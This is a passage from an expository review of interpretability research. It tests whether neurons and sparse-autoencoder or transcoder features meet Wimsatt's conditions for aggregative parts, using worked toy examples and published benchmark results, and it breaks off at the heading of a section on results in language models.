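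### Removing and adding neurons

We can delete a neuron by setting its value to zero on every input. If we delete neuron 2 from the three-feature code, features 2 and 3 both produce the vector (−0.5, 0), which gives the readouts (0, 0.25, 0.25). No readout could tell them apart, because their vectors are identical. Feature 1 can still be read out separately, but the other two have merged into one signal that means "feature 2 or feature 3".

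Deleting neuron 1 instead makes feature 1 produce (0, 0), so it disappears. Features 2 and 3 remain distinct, but their readings fall from 1 to 0.75. This deletion therefore leaves two features with their own readouts, whereas deleting the other neuron leaves only one. Predicting the result requires knowing both which neuron was deleted and how the features overlap.

If each feature has its own neuron, deleting a neuron removes exactly one feature and leaves the rest at full strength. On a strict reading, even this layer fails size scaling, because losing a feature is a change in kind. It passes if the system property is the number of features the layer represents, which falls by one for each neuron deleted. More usefully, we can predict which feature will be lost from the choice of neuron alone.

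Larger layers with superposition degrade more gradually than the three-feature code. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 50 active features, typical interference was about 0.11 of a feature's own reading. Suppose the dimensions are neurons and feature directions spread roughly evenly over them, with random signs. Deleting three quarters of the neurons weakens every reading and doubles the typical interference relative to it, to about 0.22. Over this range, the represented features change mainly in amount, as size scaling requires. If deletion continues, interference eventually becomes as large as the readings themselves and the features can no longer be recovered.

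Adding a neuron with no connections changes nothing, so the useful comparison is with a wider network trained from the start. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on many more equally important features than they could store, and found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the models learned. Because the networks were trained separately and may arrange their features differently, this result does not establish size scaling, though it resembles it. With a third dimension, for example, the three directions in our code could become orthogonal and stop interfering, so the wider network would not be the old one with a part added.

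### Regrouping neurons and combining their contributions

Suppose only feature 2 is active, so the activation vector is (−0.5, 0.87). Neuron 1 contributes −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 to the readout of feature 3, and neuron 2 contributes 0.87 × −0.87 = −0.75. Their sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, the correct value for an inactive feature.

Now suppose we split the layer into two groups of one neuron each, give each group its own readout and ReLU, and add the results. The group with neuron 1 gives 0.25. The group with neuron 2 gives 0, because the ReLU sets its −0.75 to 0. The total is 0.25, a false reading of feature 3. With one neuron per feature, each readout uses a single neuron, so the grouping does not change the result.

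The same thing happens whenever two contributions, a and b, have opposite signs, because

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≥ ReLU(a + b),

and the two sides are equal only when the contributions do not pull in opposite directions. Separate ReLUs can therefore add false readings, but they never remove any. In the three-feature code, the readout rejects an absent feature because one neuron's contribution cancels another's, and this cancellation cannot happen once the neurons are in different groups.

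Reaggregation does hold if we add the raw contributions first and apply the ReLU at the end, because we can then group the contributions however we like. But a group of neurons then has no reading of its own until the other groups have contributed. The boxes of amplifiers met a higher standard, since each box had its own gain.

Wimsatt also warns against inferring aggregativity from the form of an equation. He uses two formulas from Levins for the fitness of an organism that passes through several environments. The first averages the organism's fitness in each environment, weighted by how common that environment is, and applies when environments alternate quickly. The second multiplies the fitnesses together, each raised to the power of its environment's share, and applies when the organism spends long stretches in one environment. With two equally common environments and fitnesses of 1 and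 0.25, the average is 0.625 and the product is √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5.

The order of the environments matters, because rearranging short alternating stretches into long ones takes the organism from the case that suits the first formula to the case that suits the second. Each formula looks aggregative because its approximation leaves out the order. Similarly, the sum inside a readout makes the neurons look aggregative if one ignores the ReLU that follows.

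The ReLU also makes the neurons interact, which we can measure by removing them separately and then together. When only feature 2 is active, as before, the intact network correctly gives a reading of 0 for feature 3. The reading stays at 0 if we remove neuron 1, rises to 0.25 if we remove neuron 2, and is 0 if we remove both. The separate changes add up to 0.25, but the joint change is 0. Neuron 2 had been suppressing a false signal from neuron 1, and the fourth condition excludes this kind of inhibitory interaction.

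The halved readings found earlier, when features 1 and 2 are both active, have a slightly different cause. The two features have opposite effects on neuron 1, so strictly speaking the interaction is between features within a neuron. The neuron still has no fixed role, because it adds 0.25 to feature 2's reading when only feature 2 is active but subtracts 0.25 when feature 1 is active as well. With one neuron per feature, each neuron would affect the same reading in the same way on both inputs.

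In Levins's classification, the three-feature code resembles a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, in which one can specify each part by studying it alone but the connections determine what the whole does. One can calculate each of the false readings above from the feature directions, but not from knowing only what each neuron responds to.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

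It is tempting to take these failures as a sign of superposition. But neurons can fail all the same tests in a layer that has none. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions

W₁ = (0.71, 0.71), W₂ = (−0.71, 0.71),

where 0.71 is rounded from 0.707. Each direction lies at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, and the two are orthogonal. (The neurons need a somewhat wider range than before, say from −2 to 2, because both features together produce the vector (0, 1.41).) The features don't interfere. When both are active at strength 1, both readouts are 1.

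But both neurons are polysemantic. If we swap neuron 1's value between an input with feature 1, (0.71, 0.71), and an input with no features, (0, 0), the mixed vectors are (0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0). Their readouts are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Half of feature 1 has moved to the second input, and feature 2 now reads 0.5 in the first, although neither input contained it. This false reading is twice as large as the one in the three-feature code.

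If we had instead compared an input with feature 1 and an input with feature 2, we would have found nothing wrong, because neuron 2 has the same value on both and exchanging neuron 1's values turns each vector into the other. One successful exchange is therefore weak evidence that a layer passes the test.

The other conditions also fail. Deleting neuron 1 reduces both features to the vector (0, 0.71), so they become indistinguishable. When feature 1 is active, the two neurons contribute −0.5 and 0.5 to the readout of feature 2, which sum to the correct reading of 0. Applying a ReLU to each contribution before adding them gives 0.5 instead. Removing neuron 1 alone also produces this false reading, but removing both neurons does not, so the neurons interact.

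A rotation repairs all of this exactly. If h₁ and h₂ are the values of the two neurons, we can describe the same activation vector by two new numbers,

u = 0.71(h₁ + h₂) and v = 0.71(h₂ − h₁).

The first is the strength of feature 1 and the second is that of feature 2. If we take u and v as the parts, the layer behaves like one with a neuron for each feature. The network is the same, and only our choice of parts has changed. The layer's representation is aggregative for readouts, but the two neurons failed because they were the wrong parts.

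Shi and colleagues use a 45-degree rotation to argue that a definition of superposition should refer to the directions of features and not to the responses of neurons. Rotation leaves all overlaps between directions unchanged. So does a measure that Elhage and colleagues call the dimensionality of a feature,

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. Roughly, this is the share of a dimension that the feature has for its own use. It is 1 for every feature in the 45-degree code and in the layer with one neuron per feature. In the three-feature code it is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. The shares can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, and here three shares of 2/3 use up both. The measure separates superposition from mere rotation, but to calculate it one has to know the directions, which researchers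 usually don't know in a trained network.

### What rotation cannot repair

The three directions in the triangle are 120 degrees apart, so at most one of them can lie along an axis, however the orthogonal axes are rotated. At least two features are therefore always split across both coordinates, and swapping one coordinate between inputs moves only part of each.

Other linear changes can separate overlapping features, which a rotation can't do. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. No rotation makes them orthogonal, but we can read them along the directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The first gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, and the second gives the reverse. Taking these two readings as the parts would make the layer aggregative, even though the features overlap.

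This method works only if the layer has at least as many dimensions as features. Three features would need three readout directions, each giving 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. This is impossible in two dimensions because two features that do not lie on one line span the plane, so any readout that gives 0 for both gives 0 for everything. Shi and colleagues show that for n uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, the total squared error of any linear readout from m dimensions is at least n − m on average. For the triangle, this lower bound is 1, while a readout that always returns zero has an error of 3.

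A final ReLU permits one exception, the antipodal pair. If the pair lies along the axis of neuron 1, a positive value represents feature 1 and a negative value represents feature 2. Each readout depends on a single neuron, so exchanging that neuron's values between inputs moves whole features and creates no false readings. A layer of m neurons could hold 2m features this way and pass the exchange test, even though it is in superposition and every neuron is polysemantic. As before, though, each neuron can represent only one feature of its pair at a time.

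With more than 2m features, at least one feature direction must lie off every axis, so no rotation can make the layer pass the exchange test. The exception does not apply to ordinary ReLU neurons, because they do not take negative values. In a ReLU layer with more features than neurons, at least one feature must therefore share neurons in a way that the exchange test would detect.

### Other routes to polysemanticity

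Some neurons become polysemantic by accident during training. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied simplified models with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes led several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity then kept them there. Rotation cannot separate features that share a single neuron, because they lie along the same line. Retraining from different starting weights might separate them, since the layer has enough neurons for all the features.

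Neurons may also mix quantities because a computation requires it. To multiply two numbers x and y, a network can use the identity

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²,

with several ReLU neurons approximating each square. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Some of these neurons respond when either x or y is large, and someone who varied the two separately would probably call them polysemantic. Yet there are only two quantities, and x + y and x − y correspond to orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the originals. A rotation that recovered x and y would give cleaner readouts but would obscure how the network multiplies. For explaining the output, the mixed quantities are the better parts.

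Neuroscientists have found a similar use for mixing in the brain. According to Shi and colleagues, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found neurons in prefrontal cortex recordings that respond to combinations of task variables. This kind of nonlinear mixing spreads the population's activity over more dimensions, so a linear readout can distinguish more combinations. That does not imply that the population stores more features than it has neurons.

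A feature may also have no single direction. The survey cites evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts across several dimensions. For example, if a layer placed the twelve months around a circle, two neurons could represent all of them, and each neuron would respond to several months. Combining neuron 1's activation for one month with neuron 2's activation for another would often give a point off the circle, which would represent no month.

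Compositional codes can fail the exchange test more dramatically. Suppose three neurons that are either on or off represent eight animals by binary numbers, with 001 for a cat, 110 for a horse and 101 for an owl. Each neuron responds to four animals that have nothing obvious in common. If we replace neuron 1's value in the cat's code with its value in the horse's, the result is 101, which fully represents an owl. The layer passes the test if we want it to represent the binary digits instead of the animals, because each neuron then represents exactly one digit and the exchange changes only that digit.

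Such cases cast doubt on whether polysemanticity is a single property. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria that researchers use to call a unit monosemantic: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split into smaller components. A unit can meet some of these but not others. The paper argues that monosemanticity requires only that the unit corresponds to one causally relevant variable in the computation and that splitting it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, a neuron for x + y or for a binary digit could be monosemantic even if the inputs that activate it look unrelated.

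The inputs that most strongly activate a neuron are also an unreliable guide to what it represents. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in such inputs about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. According to the survey, nobody has yet measured how much superposition and each of the other causes contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. Polysemanticity is therefore a reason to think that neurons may be the wrong parts, but we cannot tell from it whether a rotation, another training run or a longer list of parts would be enough to fix the problem.

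The table compares the three codes, with neurons as the parts and readouts that end in a ReLU.

| Condition and test | Three features, one neuron each | Two features at 45 degrees to two neurons | Three features in two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersubstitution: move one neuron's value between inputs | holds | fails; an absent feature can read 0.5 | fails; an absent feature can read 0.25 |
| Size scaling: delete one neuron | holds for the number of features; one disappears and the rest keep full strength | fails; the two features merge | fails; two features merge, or one disappears and two weaken |
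| Reaggregation: give each group of neurons its own ReLU | holds | fails; an absent feature can read 0.5 | fails; an absent feature can read 0.25 |
| No interaction: remove neurons separately and together | holds | fails | fails |
| Effect of rotating the axes | unnecessary | repairs every failure, to the level of one neuron per feature | cannot give every feature its own axis |

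## Why did researchers replace neurons with learned dictionary features?

When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, rotating its axes generally can't give each feature its own part, so researchers began to look for a longer list of parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes three strategies that the team, at the AI company Anthropic, took from its earlier work on toy models. The first was to train networks without superposition, perhaps by keeping most neurons inactive on any one input. The second was to leave the network as it was and afterwards learn a dictionary, a long list of directions that can be added together, a few at a time, to rebuild each activation vector. The third combined the two. The team tried all three and settled on dictionaries.

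### Why sparse training was not enough

Bricken and colleagues trained some models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they describe a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature determines which token comes next. A language model's training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

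If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse activity alone would not make a language model's neurons monosemantic.

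*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces dictionary learning to neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field found in the 1990s that the entries of a dictionary learned from natural images resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. The task is to find a dictionary D and, for each vector h, a list of strengths z that is mostly zeros, so that h ≈ Dz. Classic methods search for the best z separately for every h, which takes too long for the billions of activation vectors a language model produces.

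Bricken and colleagues also worried that such a search might be too powerful. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the sparsest z exactly, and a layer of a network does not do it. A strong search might therefore recover features that the network's later layers cannot extract. They preferred a sparse autoencoder, which computes z in one step and has nearly the same form as a layer of neurons, so its power to recover features should be similar to the network's. They credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on this method earlier, and Cunningham and colleagues reached similar results in parallel.

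### How a sparse autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder is a small network that copies its input to its output through a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress. A sparse autoencoder has a middle layer that is usually wider than the input, but only a few of its units are active at once. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b),

x̂ = Df + c.

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector c, multiplies the result by a table of weights E, adds a bias b and applies the ReLU. This gives a list f with one number for each dictionary feature. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction (a column of D) by that feature's number, adds up the results and puts c back. The output x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the average of

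L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The squared distance |x − x̂|² measures how much of the vector the reconstruction misses. The sum Σ fᵢ is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The columns of D must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the numbers in f smaller.

The three-feature code from the earlier sections shows how the autoencoder recovers a feature from two neurons. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at strength 0.8, so the activation vector is 0.8 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−0.4, 0.69). Suppose also that the autoencoder has already learned the three correct directions and uses them in both E and D, with b and c set to zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the vector with each direction and gets (−0.4, 0.8, −0.4), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.8, 0). The decoder multiplies the second direction by 0.8 and returns the original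 vector, (−0.4, 0.69).

Other lists would reconstruct this vector equally well. For example, f = (0.3, 1.1, 0.3) also gives (−0.4, 0.69), because the three directions sum to zero and adding an equal amount of each changes nothing. But (0, 0.8, 0) has a lower loss because of the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0.2, its loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while the loss for (0.3, 1.1, 0.3) is 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34.

The directions start out random, and training adjusts them using only the activation vectors, without labels for the features or information about what the network later does with the vectors. An investigator can therefore use a feature's effect on the network's output as an independent check. Training also lets E and D differ. Bricken and colleagues found that when two features had similar directions in D, their rows in E were tilted further apart, which reduces interference. But the decoder always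 adds up the features' contributions without interaction, because its designers built it that way.

### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The penalty also leads the autoencoder to underestimate the strength of every feature. In the example, a bias of −0.1 would lower feature 2 from 0.8 to 0.7. This would give a squared error of 0.01 but reduce the penalty to 0.14, so the total loss would be 0.15 instead of 0.16.

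Later designs avoid this in different ways. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on the size of the values. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as setting values below the threshold to zero and leaving the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.8 stays 0.8. A gated autoencoder decides separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. According to Shi and colleagues, most of the gated design's advantage comes from learning better directions, and only a small part comes from removing the shrinkage.

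The choice of design also matters for aggregativity. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the encoder computes each feature's value without using the others' values. With TopK, a feature at 0.7 may count as active on one input and absent on another because more of the other features exceed 0.7 on the second. The features then interact in the encoder, even if they did not interact in the network.

### The 2023 comparison with neurons

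Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They chose such a small model partly because its neurons affect the output scores almost linearly, which makes a feature's effect easy to calculate. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight per neuron. They set aside 460 of these features that were never or almost never active.

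One dictionary feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. Subtracting the feature from the activation vectors made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, since the neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has sizeable entries for 27 neurons. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a very similar feature.

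The team picked this example because Arabic script is easy to identify, so comparing typical features and neurons is more informative. One member, Adam Jermyn, rated both out of 14 without knowing which was which. Since the inputs that activate a neuron most can be misleading, he judged examples from the whole range of activation. He scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not guess what the neuron represented.

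For a larger sample, the team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a description of each feature or neuron and use it to predict activations in new cases. Claude's predictions were better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge whether a feature or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

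This is fairly strong evidence that dictionary features were easier to interpret in this network, although the human ratings came from one member of the team. How much of the layer the features explained is less certain. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's output preserved 79 per cent of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues warn that explaining the remainder may take more and more features. Neel Nanda, who was not on the team, repeated the experiment on a similar model. He found that a single neuron nearly explained a feature's direction in 4 per cent of cases, and that 92 per cent of the directions were spread over more than ten neurons.

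### From production models to attribution graphs

At first it was unclear whether anyone could afford to do this for a large model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for one layer of 10,000 neurons, and that training it might cost more than training the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) briefly recounts the work that followed. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. Other groups published dictionaries for open models, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama, so researchers no longer had to train their own. Many dictionaries also describe the vectors that a model passes between layers. These vectors have no neurons, so the dictionary adds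 parts instead of replacing existing ones.

A sparse autoencoder describes the vector at one point in the network but not how the network computes with it. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders to describe that computation. A transcoder takes the input of a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output through a wider, sparsely active middle layer. It can therefore stand in for the original layer, with transcoder features in place of neurons.

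Anthropic researchers used transcoders in 2025 to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model answers a particular prompt. They replaced the layers of neurons with transcoders and froze the model's other nonlinear steps at their values on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, plus error terms for what the transcoders miss. The features are the points of the graph and the contributions are its links. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. The sums hold only for that prompt, because the frozen steps would have different values on another.

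### Benchmarks that neurons nearly match

The 2023 comparison covered one very small network. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, to compare neurons and dictionaries in larger models. They treated each neuron as a dictionary feature and also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token. The table gives some of their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters.

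| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Detecting known concepts, such as sentiment | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Separating concepts that tend to occur together | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.16 |

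The dictionaries did better on the first three measures, but the first two gaps are small, and Ye and colleagues found the third measure unstable. Neurons also did better on a test of whether a simple concept gets split among several features. But even neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.68 and 0.80 on the first two measures, so these tests hardly distinguish good parts from bad ones. The ten most active neurons were almost as easy to describe as autoencoder features but accounted for only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output.

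One member of the team also rated 50 neurons and 50 features of each kind by reading the texts that activated them most, without knowing which were which. The annotator found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons, 15 of the autoencoder features and 27 of the transcoder features, though most of the 27 tracked surface patterns such as a particular word. Neurons did badly, as they had in Anthropic's ratings, but the autoencoder features surprisingly did barely better.

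Dictionaries have also had trouble beating simpler baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose result Shabalin and Piotrowski cite, found that autoencoder features did not beat logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built autoencoders whose directions or activity patterns were partly random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs the researchers tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. If partly random features can score almost as well as learned ones, a near tie between neurons and dictionaries may be due more to the tests than to the merits of neurons.

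### Sparse circuits made of neurons

Another way to compare kinds of parts is by how few of them are needed to account for a particular behaviour. A set of parts that accounts for a behaviour is called a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and they used the difference between the two scores to measure the behaviour. To test a circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with averages and checked how much of the difference remained. They also replaced the activations inside the circuit with averages and checked how much of the difference disappeared.

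About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is about as sparse as the circuits that Arora and colleagues built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the layer's output, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

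Arora and colleagues then returned to the question about Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that the Anthropic team had found with transcoders. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most questions in a set of 50 like this one, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

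These experiments show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, and neurons, unlike a dictionary, leave no reconstruction error. But the experiments do not show that the neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both state capitals and something unrelated would give the same results as long as the test questions never involved the unrelated thing. A small circuit also does not imply that its neurons contribute independently, since 200 neurons could suffice together while interacting heavily. Arora and colleagues add that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

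### Dictionary features that are nearly neurons

Neurons and transcoders may give similar results partly because they often pick out the same parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up between 6 and 37 per cent of the dictionary, with the highest share in the largest model. They were active much more often than other features and accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all activations. They were much less common in early layers.

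Neuron features also matched the original layer better than the other features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated how a transcoder's output responds to small changes in its input and compared this with the response of the layer it replaces. With 1 as perfect agreement, the full transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored only about 0.05. When two transcoders differed only in their random starting weights, neuron features usually made up more than half of the features that appeared in both.

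Keeping only the few dozen most active neurons in a layer harms the model's predictions more than using transcoders does. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction to the layer's output, the neurons harmed predictions less than transcoders did, but they still reconstructed the output less accurately. They trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, an advantage that the ready-made transcoders presumably lacked.

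Dictionary features were still clearly better than neurons at detecting specific phrases. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The text that most activated the feature contained the phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while the text that most activated the neuron almost never did. This fits the earlier finding that neurons detect phrases like "social security" jointly. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but much harder to interpret over their whole range of activation, which Jermyn had examined in 2023.

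In one example, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons in one layer to translate the Russian word for "red". The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features that responded only to red, which is the kind of improvement dictionaries were meant to provide. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features, since a transcoder could learn a tidy combination of neurons that no later layer uses.

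## Do the effects of dictionary features add up?

When a later layer uses several dictionary features at once, they may strengthen or weaken one another's effects. The no-interaction condition requires the joint effect of two features to equal the sum of their separate effects. Whether it does depends on which effect we mean, the one on the activation vector or the one on the model's output.

### What a linear decoder guarantees

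Effects on the reconstructed activation vector add automatically, because a sparse autoencoder's decoder simply sums its features' contributions.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, make a property of this kind a requirement for interpretable features. Let z be the list of feature strengths on some input, and zᵢ the same list with every feature except i set to zero. An explanation e has independent additivity if

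e(z) ≈ Σ e(zᵢ).

Summing activation vectors is ordinary vector addition, and summing descriptions in words roughly means putting them side by side, as in "big", "blue", "ball". The argument for the requirement is that a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair behaves.

Every linear decoder satisfies independent additivity, but so do the raw coordinates of the activation vector, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore cannot use it to judge whether dictionary features are better parts than the coordinates they replace. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the dictionary because it gives a shorter description. For one GPT-2 dictionary, with about 65 of 25,000 features active at a time, they calculate that listing the active features and their strengths takes at most 1,405 bits per token. The 768 raw coordinates take 5,376 bits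 at the same precision, though the dictionary loses some information.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also expect the property to let us understand an intervention on one feature without knowing about the others. That holds for the reconstructed vector but not for what the model does with it, because language models usually rescale the activation vector to a standard length before a layer uses it. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and strengths of 3 and 4. If only the first is present, the vector has length 3, and rescaling it to length 1 gives the feature a strength of 1. If both are present, the vector has length 5, and rescaling gives the first feature a strength of 3/5. Each feature therefore weakens the other, even though their directions are orthogonal and the decoder adds them.

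### A decoder with interaction terms

A decoder doesn't have to be additive. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that sums miss some meanings, such as that of "Starbucks". If a dictionary has features for "star" and "coffee", their sum cannot distinguish the company from a mere mention of both things. An ordinary autoencoder can add a separate feature for Starbucks, but then the dictionary no longer shows how the name relates to its parts. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder:

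x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼpᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖtᵢⱼₖ.

As before, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Each pair of features also has a direction pᵢⱼ, each triple has a direction tᵢⱼₖ, and λ₂ and λ₃ set the weights of the pair and triple terms. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, removing "star" also removes the pair's contribution, so the effect of removing "star" depends on whether "coffee" is active. Storing a separate direction for every pair and triple would take far too much memory, so PolySAE builds them from a small number of shared directions. This adds about 3 per cent to the autoencoder's parameters for GPT-2 small.

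With the pair term, two features together can point in a direction that neither has alone. This does not quite solve the Starbucks problem, because the same feature strengths still give the same reconstruction, whether they come from the company's name or from a chance combination.

In tests on four language models, PolySAE improved the detection of known concepts by about 8 per cent on average, but its reconstruction error was similar to that of ordinary autoencoders. If features combined non-additively in the activation vector, one might expect the extra terms to improve reconstruction too. Koromilas and colleagues also found that the learned interactions had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often features occur together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary autoencoder features. The 0.82 is unsurprising, because covariance itself measures how features vary together. The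 0.06 suggests that the pair terms track something other than co-occurrence, though not necessarily an interaction that the network uses.

### A measure of non-additive effects

Testing whether effects on the output add requires intervening on the features and running the rest of the model. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) did this with the 16 most active dictionary features at one layer and one token position. On each prompt, they kept some of these features and subtracted the contributions of the others from the activation vector. They left everything else in the vector unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded one number, such as how much higher the model scored the correct verb than the incorrect one.

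Let S be the set of features kept and g(S) the number recorded. If the effects add, some choice of constants a₀ and aᵢ gives

g(S) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ,

where the sum runs over the features in S. The first-order SAE Additivity Residual, SAR₁, measures how badly the best such formula fails:

SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best additive formula) / (variance of g(S)).

Both the error and the variance are calculated over all possible sets S, each equally likely. A residual of 0.05 means that a sum of single effects accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

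With two features there are only four sets to consider, and the residual reduces to Δ²/(16V). Here V is the variance of the four responses and

Δ = g(both) − g(only 1) − g(only 2) + g(neither).

The table gives four invented cases.

| Neither feature | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 | Both features | Δ | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.029 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
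| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In the second row, the effects of the two features measured separately add up to 3, but their joint effect is 4. The additive formula comes closer because it uses each feature's average effect. Feature 1 adds 2 by itself and 3 when feature 2 is present, so its average effect is 2.5, and feature 2's is 1.5. With a₀ = −0.25, the formula misses every response by 0.25. Dividing the mean squared error of 0.0625 by the variance of 2.1875 gives a residual of 0.029.

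So a residual of 3 per cent can occur even when the joint effect is a third larger than the sum of the separate effects. Even when neither feature has any effect without the other, as in the third row, the residual is only 0.33. SAR₁ is a less strict test than removing two parts separately and then together, and a low value does not rule out interactions between some pairs of features.

Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the additive formula to 256 of them and measured its error on the other 128.

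### Results in language models

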